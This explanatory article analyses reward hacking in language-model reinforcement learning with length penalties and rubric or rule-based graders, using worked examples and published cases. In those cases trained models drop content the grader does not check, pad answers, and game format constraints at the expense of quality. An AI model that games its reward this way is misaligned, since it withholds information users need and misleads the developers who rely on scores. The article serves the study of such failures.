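# Reward hacking in composite rewards: length terms, graders and the content they leave unchecked

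## How a reward made of several scores trains a model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its actions a numerical score, called the reward, and making actions with higher rewards more frequent. Developers of language models use it late in training, once a model can already predict text and follow instructions. The reward is often a composite of several scores, such as one for whether an answer is right and another for how short it is. The main hazard of the method is reward hacking, in which the reward goes up while the thing its designers wanted gets worse. A composite reward that favors short answers makes this easy, because the model can raise its reward by leaving out material that none of the scores check.

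### The training loop

In each round of training, the model (called the policy) writes several responses to the same prompt. The responses differ because the model picks each token, a word or piece of a word, at random according to its own probabilities. Each response is called a rollout. For a coding agent, a rollout is a complete run, including every file it opened and every command it issued. A grader scores the rollouts, and an update to the model's parameters then makes the better-scored ones more likely and the worse-scored ones less likely.

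Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced in the training of a mathematics model, is a common version of this loop. In GRPO a rollout's score matters only by comparison with the other rollouts for the same prompt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Aᵢ is the group-relative advantage. Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets it right three times, for rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. When the grader scores only the finished response, every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, so a pointless paragraph in a correct answer becomes more likely along with the rest of the answer. *DeepSeekMath*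 used 64 rollouts per question. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding agent from the code editor company Cursor, keeps the groups but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The training loop can only reinforce what appears in the samples. *DeepSeekMath* reports that training made the majority-vote answer among the samples correct more often but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was right, which suggests that training mostly shifted probability toward answers the model could already produce. This pattern doesn't always hold, since Cursor saw both its average score and its best-of-several score rise. Either way, if a model leaves something out in one rollout of a group and that rollout scores highest, the next update makes the omission more common.

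Most versions of the loop include a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which discourages the model from moving its token probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and *DeepSeekMath* used a value of 0.04. GRPO puts the penalty in the training objective, not the reward, so the penalty does not alter the advantages.

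A KL penalty discourages large changes to the model, whether or not they help. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied a grader that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. They proved that no correction based only on the grader's output and the model's state can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct responses. The result covers KL regularisation. Some developers train without a KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, uses GRPO without one.

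### Kinds of grader

The verdict is the score the grader gives a response before any other term enters the reward. Where a question has one right answer, a short program can produce the verdict. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes asking the model to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, where a rule can check it. For programming problems, the grader compiles the code and runs it on test cases. The company's later reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, was also scored on whether it put its reasoning and its answer inside the right markers, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), so its reward was already a simple composite.

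DeepSeek calls rule-based checks resistant to manipulation. That seems fair compared with the alternatives, though Moya and colleagues give the exception of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs the tests omit.

Many tasks have no answer key. For these, a developer can train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. It typically learns from pairs of responses to the same question in which one was better. DeepSeek used a reward model for creative writing, among other things. But a developer can learn little from a single score for overall quality about why a response earned it.

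The other option is a judge with a rubric. A rubric is a weighted list of criteria for one prompt, and the judge, itself a language model, marks each criterion as met or not met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the marks into one number as follows. Criteria with positive weights describe things the response should contain, criteria with negative weights describe faults, and

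verdict = (positive weights met + sizes of negative weights avoided) / (sizes of all weights)

which always lies between 0 and 1. Take a medical question whose rubric gives 5 points for naming the likely diagnosis, 3 for saying when to seek urgent care and −2 for recommending an unsafe dose. A response that names the diagnosis, omits the warning and recommends no unsafe dose gets (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

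*CLR-voyance* (2026), a system for clinical decision support, uses a different formula. It adds up the points of every criterion the judge marks as true, including negative ones, divides by the total of the positive points alone and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The same response then scores 5/8, or about 0.63. An empty response would score 0.2 under the first formula, because it avoids the unsafe dose, and 0 under this one. Credit for an empty response matters in any design that also penalizes length. The difference does not arise in the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, whose data contain only positive weights.

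### Adding a charge for length

The basic composite reward with a length term is

R = verdict − λ × length

where length is the number of tokens in the response and λ, the length weight, is the reward lost per token. With λ = 0.001, a thousand tokens cost as much as the whole difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Applied to the four rollouts above, with made-up lengths, the formula gives:

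| Rollout | Verdict | Tokens | Advantage, verdict only | R at λ = 0.001 | Advantage, with length term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | +0.58 | 0.9 | +0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 200 | +0.58 | 0.8 | +0.57 |
| 3 | 1 | 300 | +0.58 | 0.7 | +0.34 |
| 4 | 0 | 200 | −1.73 | −0.2 | −1.71 |

The wrong answer fares about as badly as before. Among the right ones, training now favours the shortest.

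*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that without a length term, a correct answer of 50 tokens earns the same reward as a correct answer of 2,000, and links models' habit of generating thousands of tokens to this equal reward. In their survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhu and Li (2025) describe models that produce long, redundant chains of reasoning for trivial questions, which wastes computing resources and keeps users waiting. They also report that very long reasoning does not consistently improve results across tasks.

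Readers have reasons to want shorter responses, but graders often reward longer ones. Most rubric criteria check whether something is present, so a longer response has more chances to score points and loses none for padding unless a criterion penalises it. Consistent with this, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model to the model it started from, while judges without the rubric preferred the starting model and rated the trained one lower on conciseness, relevance and factual correctness. The rubric gains came with longer responses that made more claims. The researchers note that the evidence on length is correlational, but it still gives designers a reason to penalise length.

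Length penalties are most familiar from reasoning models. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) adds one to the task reward and weakens it on problems the model seldom solves, so that the model can reason at greater length on hard problems. In prompt compression, the task itself is to produce a shorter text. *Cmprsr* (2025) uses GRPO to train a model to shorten another model's input, with one reward for hitting a target length and a second for keeping the information the task needs. Coding agents have long runs and also a lot to read. Cursor penalizes its agent for tokens, tool calls and turns, with a penalty that grows more slowly as the run gets longer.

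An experiment with a compressor for coding agents gives some idea of how much these designs depend on the verdict. *CoACT* (2026) shortens what an agent reads while it works, and selects training examples with two rewards, one for preserving the agent's next action and one for reducing length. With both rewards, the agent solved 60.5% of its software tasks at the first attempt. When the researchers removed the action reward, so that length dominated the selection, the figure fell to 50.0%.

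Designers also attach terms other than length to a verdict. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, adds scores for format, citation quality and tool use to a rubric score, and gives the rubric the largest weight. Length is a problem because any model can easily improve its length score by writing less.

### Reward hacking and honest trade-offs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term its first formal definition. They distinguish a true reward, which captures what the designers want (the intended quality), from a proxy reward, which training actually uses. Write J for the average reward that a policy earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

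J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In words, a move from π to π′ raises the reward in use and lowers the one that matters.

Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A proxy that rewards only a clean attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores only the kitchen is safe, because no set of rooms that scores higher on it is worth less to the owner. In this example, an omission is harmless as long as everything left out, taken together, matters no more than any single thing the reward includes, a condition that few written answers meet.

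Skalse and colleagues prove that if every possible policy is allowed, including those that act at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only when one of them is constant and so scores all policies the same. Nearly every useful reward is therefore hackable in this strict sense. A designer still needs to know whether training will move from the better policy to the worse one, and Moya and colleagues offer a version of the definition that can be used in calculations. Suppose that during training the share of responses the grader accepts rises from 60% to 70%, while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. The reward has improved, but the share of all responses that are both accepted and correct has fallen from 54% to 49%. In their experiment with a language model, reward likewise rose while correctness fell.

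Some hacks exploit a bug in the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes these from cases where the agent's behaviour is valid under the scoring rules but the rules are wrong, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. A model that drops content to save length is an example of the second kind, since it exploits no bug.

A fall in quality under a length penalty is not necessarily a hack, however. Designers who add the penalty accept some loss in exchange for brevity, and the model may be making the trade they asked for. A run in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell such a trade from a hack. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, with the basic reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token, and a KL coefficient of 0.04. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the average response fell from 78.4 tokens to 29.4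 within 50 training steps, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%.

Putting those test results into the reward formula gives an average reward of about 0.15 at the start and 0.21 at step 50, so the model improved by its own measure. This is only a rough guide to the reward during training, which came from other questions. At λ = 0.005, two tokens are worth one percentage point of accuracy, so saving 49 tokens was worth about 24 points, while accuracy fell by 18. If the designers valued tokens at that rate, the trade was a good one and the word "hacking" does not apply. If they wanted the same accuracy in fewer words, the run fits the definition of Skalse and colleagues exactly. The run served as a baseline for a competing method, so λ may have had little tuning. The training curves can't settle which description is right, because that depends on what the designers wanted, and λ is only their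 guess at it.

Some evidence suggests that heavy length penalties are a poor choice even for designers who would accept some loss of accuracy. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) compared three length weights and found that a larger one shortened responses faster and reduced accuracy faster. The larger weight also lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length. Part of that loss therefore made responses no shorter, and it is hard to see it as a tradeoff anyone chose. *EffComp* (2026), another prompt compressor, sets the balance between accuracy and compression by hand and favors accuracy to avoid extreme compression.

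In all these cases the damage appeared in the verdict, so the designers could see it and reduce λ. If the model had instead deleted the units, the caveats or the working, an answer checker that reads only the boxed number would not have detected the loss.

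## Why unchecked content is the first thing to go

Whether training removes material like this depends on what each piece of a response earns and what it costs. Treat a response as a set of separate statements. Statement i is lᵢ tokens long, raises the verdict by vᵢ and is worth uᵢ to the reader. If the verdict is simply the sum of what the statements earn, then the basic reward with a length term becomes

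R = Σ (vᵢ − λ·lᵢ)

where the sum runs over the statements in the response. Taking statement i out changes R by λ·lᵢ − vᵢ, so the response scores higher with the statement than without it only if

vᵢ > λ·lᵢ

This condition does not include uᵢ, the content's value to the reader. Unchecked content has vᵢ = 0, so deleting it increases the reward for any positive λ, however much the reader needs it.

### An incident summary

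Suppose a model summarises computer outages for the engineer who takes over the next shift. For one outage a good summary makes six statements, each 20 tokens long when written out in full:

1. Payments failed from 14:05 to 14:50.
2. An expired security certificate caused the failure.
3. Only customers in Europe had problems.
4. An engineer installed a new certificate.
5. Some customers paid twice and are still waiting for refunds.
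6. The certificate on the backup server expires on Friday.

The grader's list covers the first four facts, each worth 0.25, but not the last two. At λ = 0.002, each statement lowers the reward by 0.04.

| Version | Verdict | Tokens | R at λ = 0.002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six statements | 1 | 120 | 0.76 |
| Four checked, one unchecked | 1 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Four checked only | 1 | 80 | 0.84 |
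| Three checked only | 0.75 | 60 | 0.63 |
| Empty response | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best-scoring summary leaves out the refunds and the Friday deadline, the two things the next engineer has to act on. If a GRPO group contained only the first three versions, their verdicts would tie and their advantages would be −1.22, 0 and +1.22. These values would stay the same however small λ is, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The complete summary would get −1.22, a strongly negative advantage of the kind that usually goes to a wrong answer.

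Tuning λ doesn't help. A checked statement adds 0.25 to the reward and takes 20 tokens, or 0.0125 per token. For every λ between 0 and 0.0125, the version with only the four checked statements scores highest. Above 0.0125, the length penalty for each statement exceeds any reward it adds, so the empty response scores highest. At λ = 0.013, for example, the full summary scores −0.56, the four checked statements score −0.04 and the empty response scores 0. At λ = 0, the full summary and the four checked statements tie, so even without a length penalty, including the other two statements doesn't raise the score.

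Statements in a real response differ in length and in how much they add to the grader's score. As λ rises, the reward favours first dropping the statements that add the least score per token. Unchecked content adds nothing, so it is dropped before anything that adds even a little.

The same inequality also makes length terms useful. A sentence that repeats an earlier one adds nothing to the score, because the grader has already given the point, and it adds nothing for the reader. Deleting the repetition raises the reward for the same reason as deleting the refund warning, so no choice of λ can remove one and keep the other.

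### Padding

The inequality also explains why models add worthless material. A statement with uᵢ = 0 raises the reward whenever it adds more to the verdict than the length term subtracts. Suppose the model can't identify what caused the outage and adds a 20-token sentence listing several possible causes. If the grader gives the point for the cause one time in five, the sentence adds 0.05 to the verdict on average and the length term subtracts 0.04, so the average reward rises by 0.01.

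*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a case of this in a model that names emotions. The scoring ignored synonyms, so extra words were not penalised and each one raised the chance of matching the reference answer. The model produced long lists of emotion words, and the researchers responded by multiplying the accuracy reward by a length penalty. In *CoRe* (2026), a model that rewrites queries for a video search service learned to append clauses naming several things the user might have meant. The relevance model that supplied the score slightly favoured overlapping keywords, so the extra clauses raised the score for videos that users had clicked. The reward was also calculated from each query only up to a fixed cap, so tokens past the cap had no effect on the reward. The researchers added one factor that lowers the reward for queries over a target length and another that penalises hitting the cap.

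A designer can estimate vᵢ before any training by editing responses and scoring them again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) did this with the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, under a rubric reward with no length term. Naming a medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing the answer changed it. So content can be almost unchecked even when a rubric includes it, if the rubric spreads its weight over many other criteria. If the recommendation took 30 tokens, any λ above about 0.0003 would favour deleting it.

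According to the paper, this happens because a rubric with additive scoring gives the same score for a correct decision about urgent care as for a reminder to drink water, although the decision needs clinical reasoning that the model can't reliably do. Difficulty therefore weighs against including an item, as length does. The policy trained on this reward wrote answers four times as long as before.

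### The general results

Economists studied the same problem in pay schemes. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered employers who can measure only part of a worker's job. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests did not measure.

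Their simplest formal result concerns a building contractor who divides attention between t₁, spent on things the homeowner cannot measure, such as courtesy and care over details, and t₂, spent on things the homeowner can measure, such as finishing on time. How hard the work is for the contractor depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, and the contractor is content to do a certain amount of it for a fixed wage. With no bonus, the contractor will divide the work as the homeowner wishes. With any bonus for finishing on time, moving an hour from t₁ to t₂ raises the contractor's pay without adding work, so t₁ falls to zero and the job becomes worthless to the homeowner. The best contract in this model therefore pays a fixed wage and no bonus.

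In the incident summary, brevity is the measured task and λ is the bonus. Unchecked content competes with brevity for the same tokens, so the size of the bonus makes no difference. The fixed wage corresponds to leaving length out of the reward. Designers can do this, but they have reasons to want shorter responses. Unlike the homeowner in the model, they can often extend what they measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a similar result for AI systems in general. In their model, a person always prefers more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited shared resources constrain how much of them is possible at once. A robot maximises a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes. Their first theorem states that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value.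 Otherwise, the robot could still score higher by lowering a missing attribute slightly and using the freed resource to increase one in the proxy. We can apply this to a response by treating brevity as an attribute in the proxy. A statement the proxy doesn't check is then a missing attribute, and its lowest possible value is being left out of the response.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome need not be bad. Their second theorem gives conditions under which optimisation is certain to end with utility below any chosen level. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall very low. The second condition limits how far the theorem applies to written answers, because a statement that has been left out can't be reduced any further. The most an omission can lose is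 what the statement was worth, which for the incident summary could mean a second outage on Friday.

Their example is a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward only the first two. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. A designer who checked quality only early in the run would see it improve.

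They also analyse two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep fixed every attribute the proxy omits. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then also a gain in utility, though they acknowledge that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and partly unknown. The second is to choose the proxy's attributes by sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resource. In a response, this corresponds to uᵢ/lᵢ, the value to the reader per token. If the proxy covers the most sensitive attributes and the robot wastes no resources, small steps that raise the proxy also raise utility. This guarantee holds only near the starting point, so the designer has to revise the proxy as training proceeds.

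A more recent paper, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026), allows for a model that has already absorbed some of its designers' aims. It assumes that a share g of the model's behaviour follows the evaluation and the rest follows what the designers want. A quality that deserves weight wᵢ then gets only (1 − g)·wᵢ if the evaluation misses it, while a quality that the evaluation covers gets an additional amount. The model puts too little effort into the missed qualities but doesn't necessarily abandon them. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium and not a correctable bug, but their proof shows only that some shortfall exists whenever the evaluation misses something, not that the shortfall is large. They ran no experiments, and the proof assumes that a model's behaviour can be described as maximising a weighted sum.

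### Content that shares its sentences

The keep-or-delete inequality treats statements as separate items, but in real sentences they often aren't separate. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines two tasks as substitutes when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and as complements when it lowers that cost. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the best contract rewards the measured task more strongly when the measured and unmeasured tasks are complements. When they are substitutes, the best reward is weaker and can be negative.

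Suppose the summary reads "Payments failed from 14:05 to 14:50, and some customers paid twice." Deleting the whole sentence loses 0.25 in reward, far more than the shorter length gains. But the model can delete only the second half, which the grader doesn't check. If that half is eight tokens long, deleting it gains 0.016 and loses nothing. Putting unchecked content in the same sentence as checked content protects it only when the model can't easily write one without the other.

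The model is less likely to drop working that it needs to reach a checked answer. Even if the grader checks only the final number, the working has a positive vᵢ because deleting it makes the number more likely to be wrong. Steps that help the reader follow the answer but don't improve the model's accuracy don't get this value. Similarly, in Wang and Huang's model, correlation between evaluated and unevaluated qualities reduces the shortfall but doesn't remove it.

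Unchecked content can also make a response more likely to fail a check. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied rewards that check only whether a response obeys a constraint on its form. When a prompt asked for exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. That answer scored 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for its answer to the same question without the constraint. Under a rule like this, each sentence of explanation risks adding a sixth number, so substance probably has a negative vᵢ and the reward favours deleting it even at λ = 0.

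Yoon and colleagues then trained models in five configurations on rewards of this kind, with no length term. The average share of constraints satisfied on a separate benchmark rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average answer quality, as rated by another language model, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell in all five configurations.

A reward without a length term can still shorten responses. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), rewarding only the correct final label cut the model's explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50. At λ = 0, the inequality predicts no preference for or against an explanation that doesn't affect the label. The researchers changed how they normalised rewards to reduce a length-dependent bias in the GRPO updates, so some of the pressure to shorten explanations may have come from the update rule.

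### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

A KL penalty should slow the loss of unchecked content if the starting model usually includes it. An idealised calculation shows by how much. Maximising the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model has a known solution:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

The trained model gives response y its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. If the reference model includes or omits each statement independently, training multiplies the odds of omitting an unchecked statement by exp(λ·lᵢ/β). It multiplies the odds of including a checked one by exp((vᵢ − λ·lᵢ)/β). For the incident summary at λ = 0.002, suppose the reference model omits a given unchecked statement 10% of the time and includes a given checked one 50% of the time:

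| β | Omits the unchecked statement | Includes the checked statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 10.9% | 62.8% |
| 0.04 | 23.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.001 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With β = 0.04, the omission becomes more than twice as common. Raising β to 0.4 nearly prevents this increase, but the model also learns much less of what the grader checks, because β divides both exponents.

The experiments fit this pattern. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a KL penalty with β = 0.04 restored the quality lost in rubric training, but only by keeping the model close to its untrained state on everything the researchers measured, including the rubric score that training was supposed to raise. The table's values of β don't transfer directly to that experiment, where 0.04 was enough to stop most of the learning. Yoon and colleagues used a weaker KL penalty, with β = 0.001, and their models lost quality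 despite it.

### Omissions that never appear in the samples

Training reinforces only what the model samples, so an omission can't spread if it occurs in no rollout. If every rollout for the outage contains all six statements in the same number of tokens, training on those rollouts changes nothing.

An exploit that needs an unusual sequence of commands may be too rare for training to find, but leaving out a sentence takes no skill, and language models often do it by chance. If a model omits the refund statement in only 1% of its summaries, a group of 64 rollouts has a 47% chance of containing at least one omission. In a group of eight the chance is about 8%, which still produces many omissions over thousands of prompts.

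How common an exploit is at the start affects how training proceeds. Moya and colleagues tested this in contextual bandits, a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which each decision stands alone. Their grader rewarded correct responses and exploits equally. When exploits made up 10% of the accepted responses at the start, training improved both reward and correctness over the period they recorded. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell throughout. This is partly because an exploit contributes to each update in proportion to how often it appears, so an increase in its share tends to lead to further increases.

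They found a more extreme result with a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that had those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The test favoured the exploit in one respect, because 30% of the examples the model was first trained on included it. However, copying the hint earned no more reward than solving the task, whereas under a length term a summary without the refund warning scores higher than one with it. A low starting rate of the exploit therefore probably protects unchecked content less than it protected correctness in the bandits.

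## Where it has been seen: summaries, factual answers, reasoning traces and programs

In some of the training runs where responses lost content, the reward included an explicit length term. In others it did not, but the grader penalised only errors, so adding a detail risked a penalty and omitting it did not. That risk alone can shorten a text, as it did with news summarisers.

### News summaries

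Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, tried to stop models from inventing facts in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Their grader was a classifier that estimates the probability that an article entails a summary, meaning that everything in the summary follows from the article. The reward combined the logarithm of this probability with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, and had no length term.

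A simplified calculation shows why this reward favours short summaries. Suppose each detail follows from the article with probability p, independently of the others, and the classifier's estimates are accurate. A summary with n details then earns

log(pⁿ) = n·log p

Because p is below 1, log p is negative, and each detail lowers the reward by the same amount. At p = 0.95 the loss is about 0.05 per detail. The reward therefore acts as if it had a length term that counts details instead of tokens, and only the KL penalty counteracts this effect.

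The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, behaved roughly as this predicts. With a weak KL penalty, the share of summaries that the classifier accepted rose from 63.9% to 94.7%, and average length fell from 21.7 tokens to 17.7. With a stronger penalty and less random sampling, acceptance reached only 83.2% and length fell to 20.1. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, ended up writing summaries half as long as the reference summaries, under settings that barely changed the length of the larger models' summaries. Roit and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages uninformative summaries better when the reference model is larger, because a larger model gives them a lower probability.

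To find out what the summaries had lost, they compared summaries of the same article from successive stages of training and picked 60 cases in which the classifier's output had changed, usually from reject to accept. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail such as a place or a time. For example, one summary originally reported that two people had been arrested on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy died at a water park, but the later version mentioned the arrests without the suspected offence. In 13 other cases, the model had replaced a specific detail with a vaguer one, such as changing astronauts' landing in Florida to their return to Earth.

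Human raters preferred the shorter summaries, which counts against calling this reward hacking. Three people rated each of 100 summaries from the largest model. The share of ratings that found a summary faithful to its article rose from 27.3% to 56.6%, the share that found it more concise rose from 35.0% to 61.0%, and the share that found it covered the important information rose from 61.6% to 78.0%. The training data probably explains much of this. The "summary" in this dataset is the article's opening sentence, which often contains facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. Earlier research found that only about 20% of these sentences follow from the remaining text. The starting model had therefore learned to add details that the article text did not support, and many of the deleted details were presumably of this kind. The yes-or-no question about importance does not measure how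 much true detail was also deleted.

The size of the loss seems to depend on how often the starting model was wrong. On summaries of Reddit posts, where the classifier already accepted 94.1% of that model's output, the same method cut average length only from 27.7 tokens to 26.6. This fits the calculation, since log p is close to zero when nearly every detail is safe.

### Long factual answers

Longer answers give a model another way to avoid errors, which is to talk about something easier. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer questions in several paragraphs. Their grader, VeriScore, splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one against web search results. The basic reward was

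F / (T + 1)

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that the search results support. This is nearly the same as factual precision, F/T. The researchers added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero.

In their introduction, they report that a model rewarded only for factuality learns to write much shorter and less detailed answers, because one correct fact gives the same precision as fifty. Their published results are more mixed. Before reinforcement learning, they sampled ten answers to each question and trained the model to imitate the most precise one. This raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut the average number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. This stage also taught the model to reason before answering, so selecting for precision may not account for the whole drop. Reinforcement learning on precision then raised the number of supported claims to 30.0, well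 above the original model's 23.5.

The formula for the reward helps explain the increase. Suppose a model is considering one more claim, with probability q of being supported. Adding it raises the expected reward if

(F + q) / (T + 2) > F / (T + 1), which simplifies to q > F / (T + 1)

So adding a claim raises the expected reward if the claim's probability of being right is higher than the answer's current score, and deleting a claim raises it if that probability is lower. This holds whether or not the claim helps to answer the question. The added 1 also penalises very short answers, so a single correct claim scores 0.5 and fifty correct claims score 0.98.

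A model can therefore score well by replacing difficult, relevant facts with easy, general ones. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this with two further terms, one that rewards detail and one that rewards relevance:

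R = F / (T + 1) + a·log(1 + F) + b·[the answer beats a reference answer]

The bracket equals 1 when a language model judges the answer better than a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b set how much detail and relevance count. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

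| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (b = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01, b = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
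| All three (a = 0.1, b = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail term alone increased precision and the number of correct facts, but it lowered the win rate to 36.9%. The model was adding correct statements that had little to do with the question. The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50%, but a heavier weight on detail pushed it below 50% again.

Controlling length did not solve the problem either. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. They matched lengths because more accurate answers tend to be shorter, and earlier training had exploited that difference. The resulting model made slightly more supported claims than the original, 25.7 on average, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Its answers were less relevant to readers' questions, which counting tokens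 or facts does not measure.

The evidence for the repair is limited because both the relevance term and the win rate come from language model judges. The two come from different models, but no human raters checked the results.

### Job descriptions

The job search at LinkedIn does have an explicit length term. A small language model there, the ranker, reads a search query and a job description and estimates the probability that they match. Descriptions have a median length of about 900 tokens, which makes ranking slow. In *Scaling Up Large Language Models Serving Systems for Semantic Job Search*, Behdin, Song and colleagues (2025) describe training a second model to summarise the descriptions in advance. Its reward is the sum of two terms:

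- The agreement term penalises the KL divergence between the ranker's yes-or-no probabilities for the summary and those for the full description. The ranker itself doesn't change during training.
- The length term penalises summaries that are long relative to the original.

In one version of the length term, r is the summary's length divided by the length of the description, and a summary with r above 1/3 loses

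w·((r − 1/3) / (2/3))²

where w is the weight of the penalty. A summary with r at or below 1/3 loses nothing, and neither does the summary of any description under 256 tokens. At w = 10, a summary half as long as the original loses 0.625. At w = 0.1, it loses about 0.006.

The model compressed past the target even though this design gives it no direct gain for doing so. With w = 0, the summaries were 66% shorter than the originals, which is about the target. They were 84% shorter at w = 0.1 and 94% shorter at w = 10. The loss in ranking quality grew from 1.0% to 2.4% over the same range. Behdin and colleagues explain that summary length varies from sample to sample, so when the penalty for exceeding the target is heavy, the model hedges by staying well below it. A designer therefore can't predict the final length from the target ratio.

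The version they chose for the product penalises every summary in proportion to r², with w = 0.4. It shortens descriptions by 93% and lowers ranking quality by 2%. Removing the descriptions lowers quality by 9%, so the summaries keep most of the descriptions' value to the ranker in a small fraction of the tokens. Quality fell steeply once compression passed 93% to 95%, and the researchers think this was because the summariser had to drop information the ranker used.

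The reward doesn't check anything in a job description that leaves the ranker's probabilities unchanged, such as the language it is written in. The trained model tended to summarise in English even when the description was in another language, which the researchers attribute to an English prompt and a ranker trained on English descriptions. The length term would also favour English wherever the English version takes fewer tokens.

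This is hard to count as damage, because the summaries exist to feed the ranker and the reward includes the ranker's output. The prompt compressor Cmprsr has a similar advantage, since another model's task performance shows much of what the compressed text needs to keep. If LinkedIn showed the same summaries to job seekers, the loss could be serious. For example, an application deadline probably has little effect on a relevance score, but an applicant needs it.

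LinkedIn also tested the compressed ranking system on live traffic, where it reduced poor matches among the top ten results by 26.7% compared with a search that had no ranker. This shows that the system as a whole was useful, but not that the summaries kept everything important.

### Reasoning traces

ShorterBetter penalises length in a reasoning model's trace, the working it writes out before it answers. The target is the shortest correct rollout in each group, and longer ones are penalised. *Beyond Token Length* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tracked a 7-billion-parameter model as training under this reward continued. The model was still shortening its responses after 600 steps, and eventually its thinking section was empty. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was stable for the first 200 steps, then declined as the responses kept shrinking.

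The way ShorterBetter sets its target probably contributes to this. The target is the length of the shortest correct rollout in the group, so it is likely to fall each time the model learns to write shorter answers. The reward does not specify a length at which the trace is short enough.

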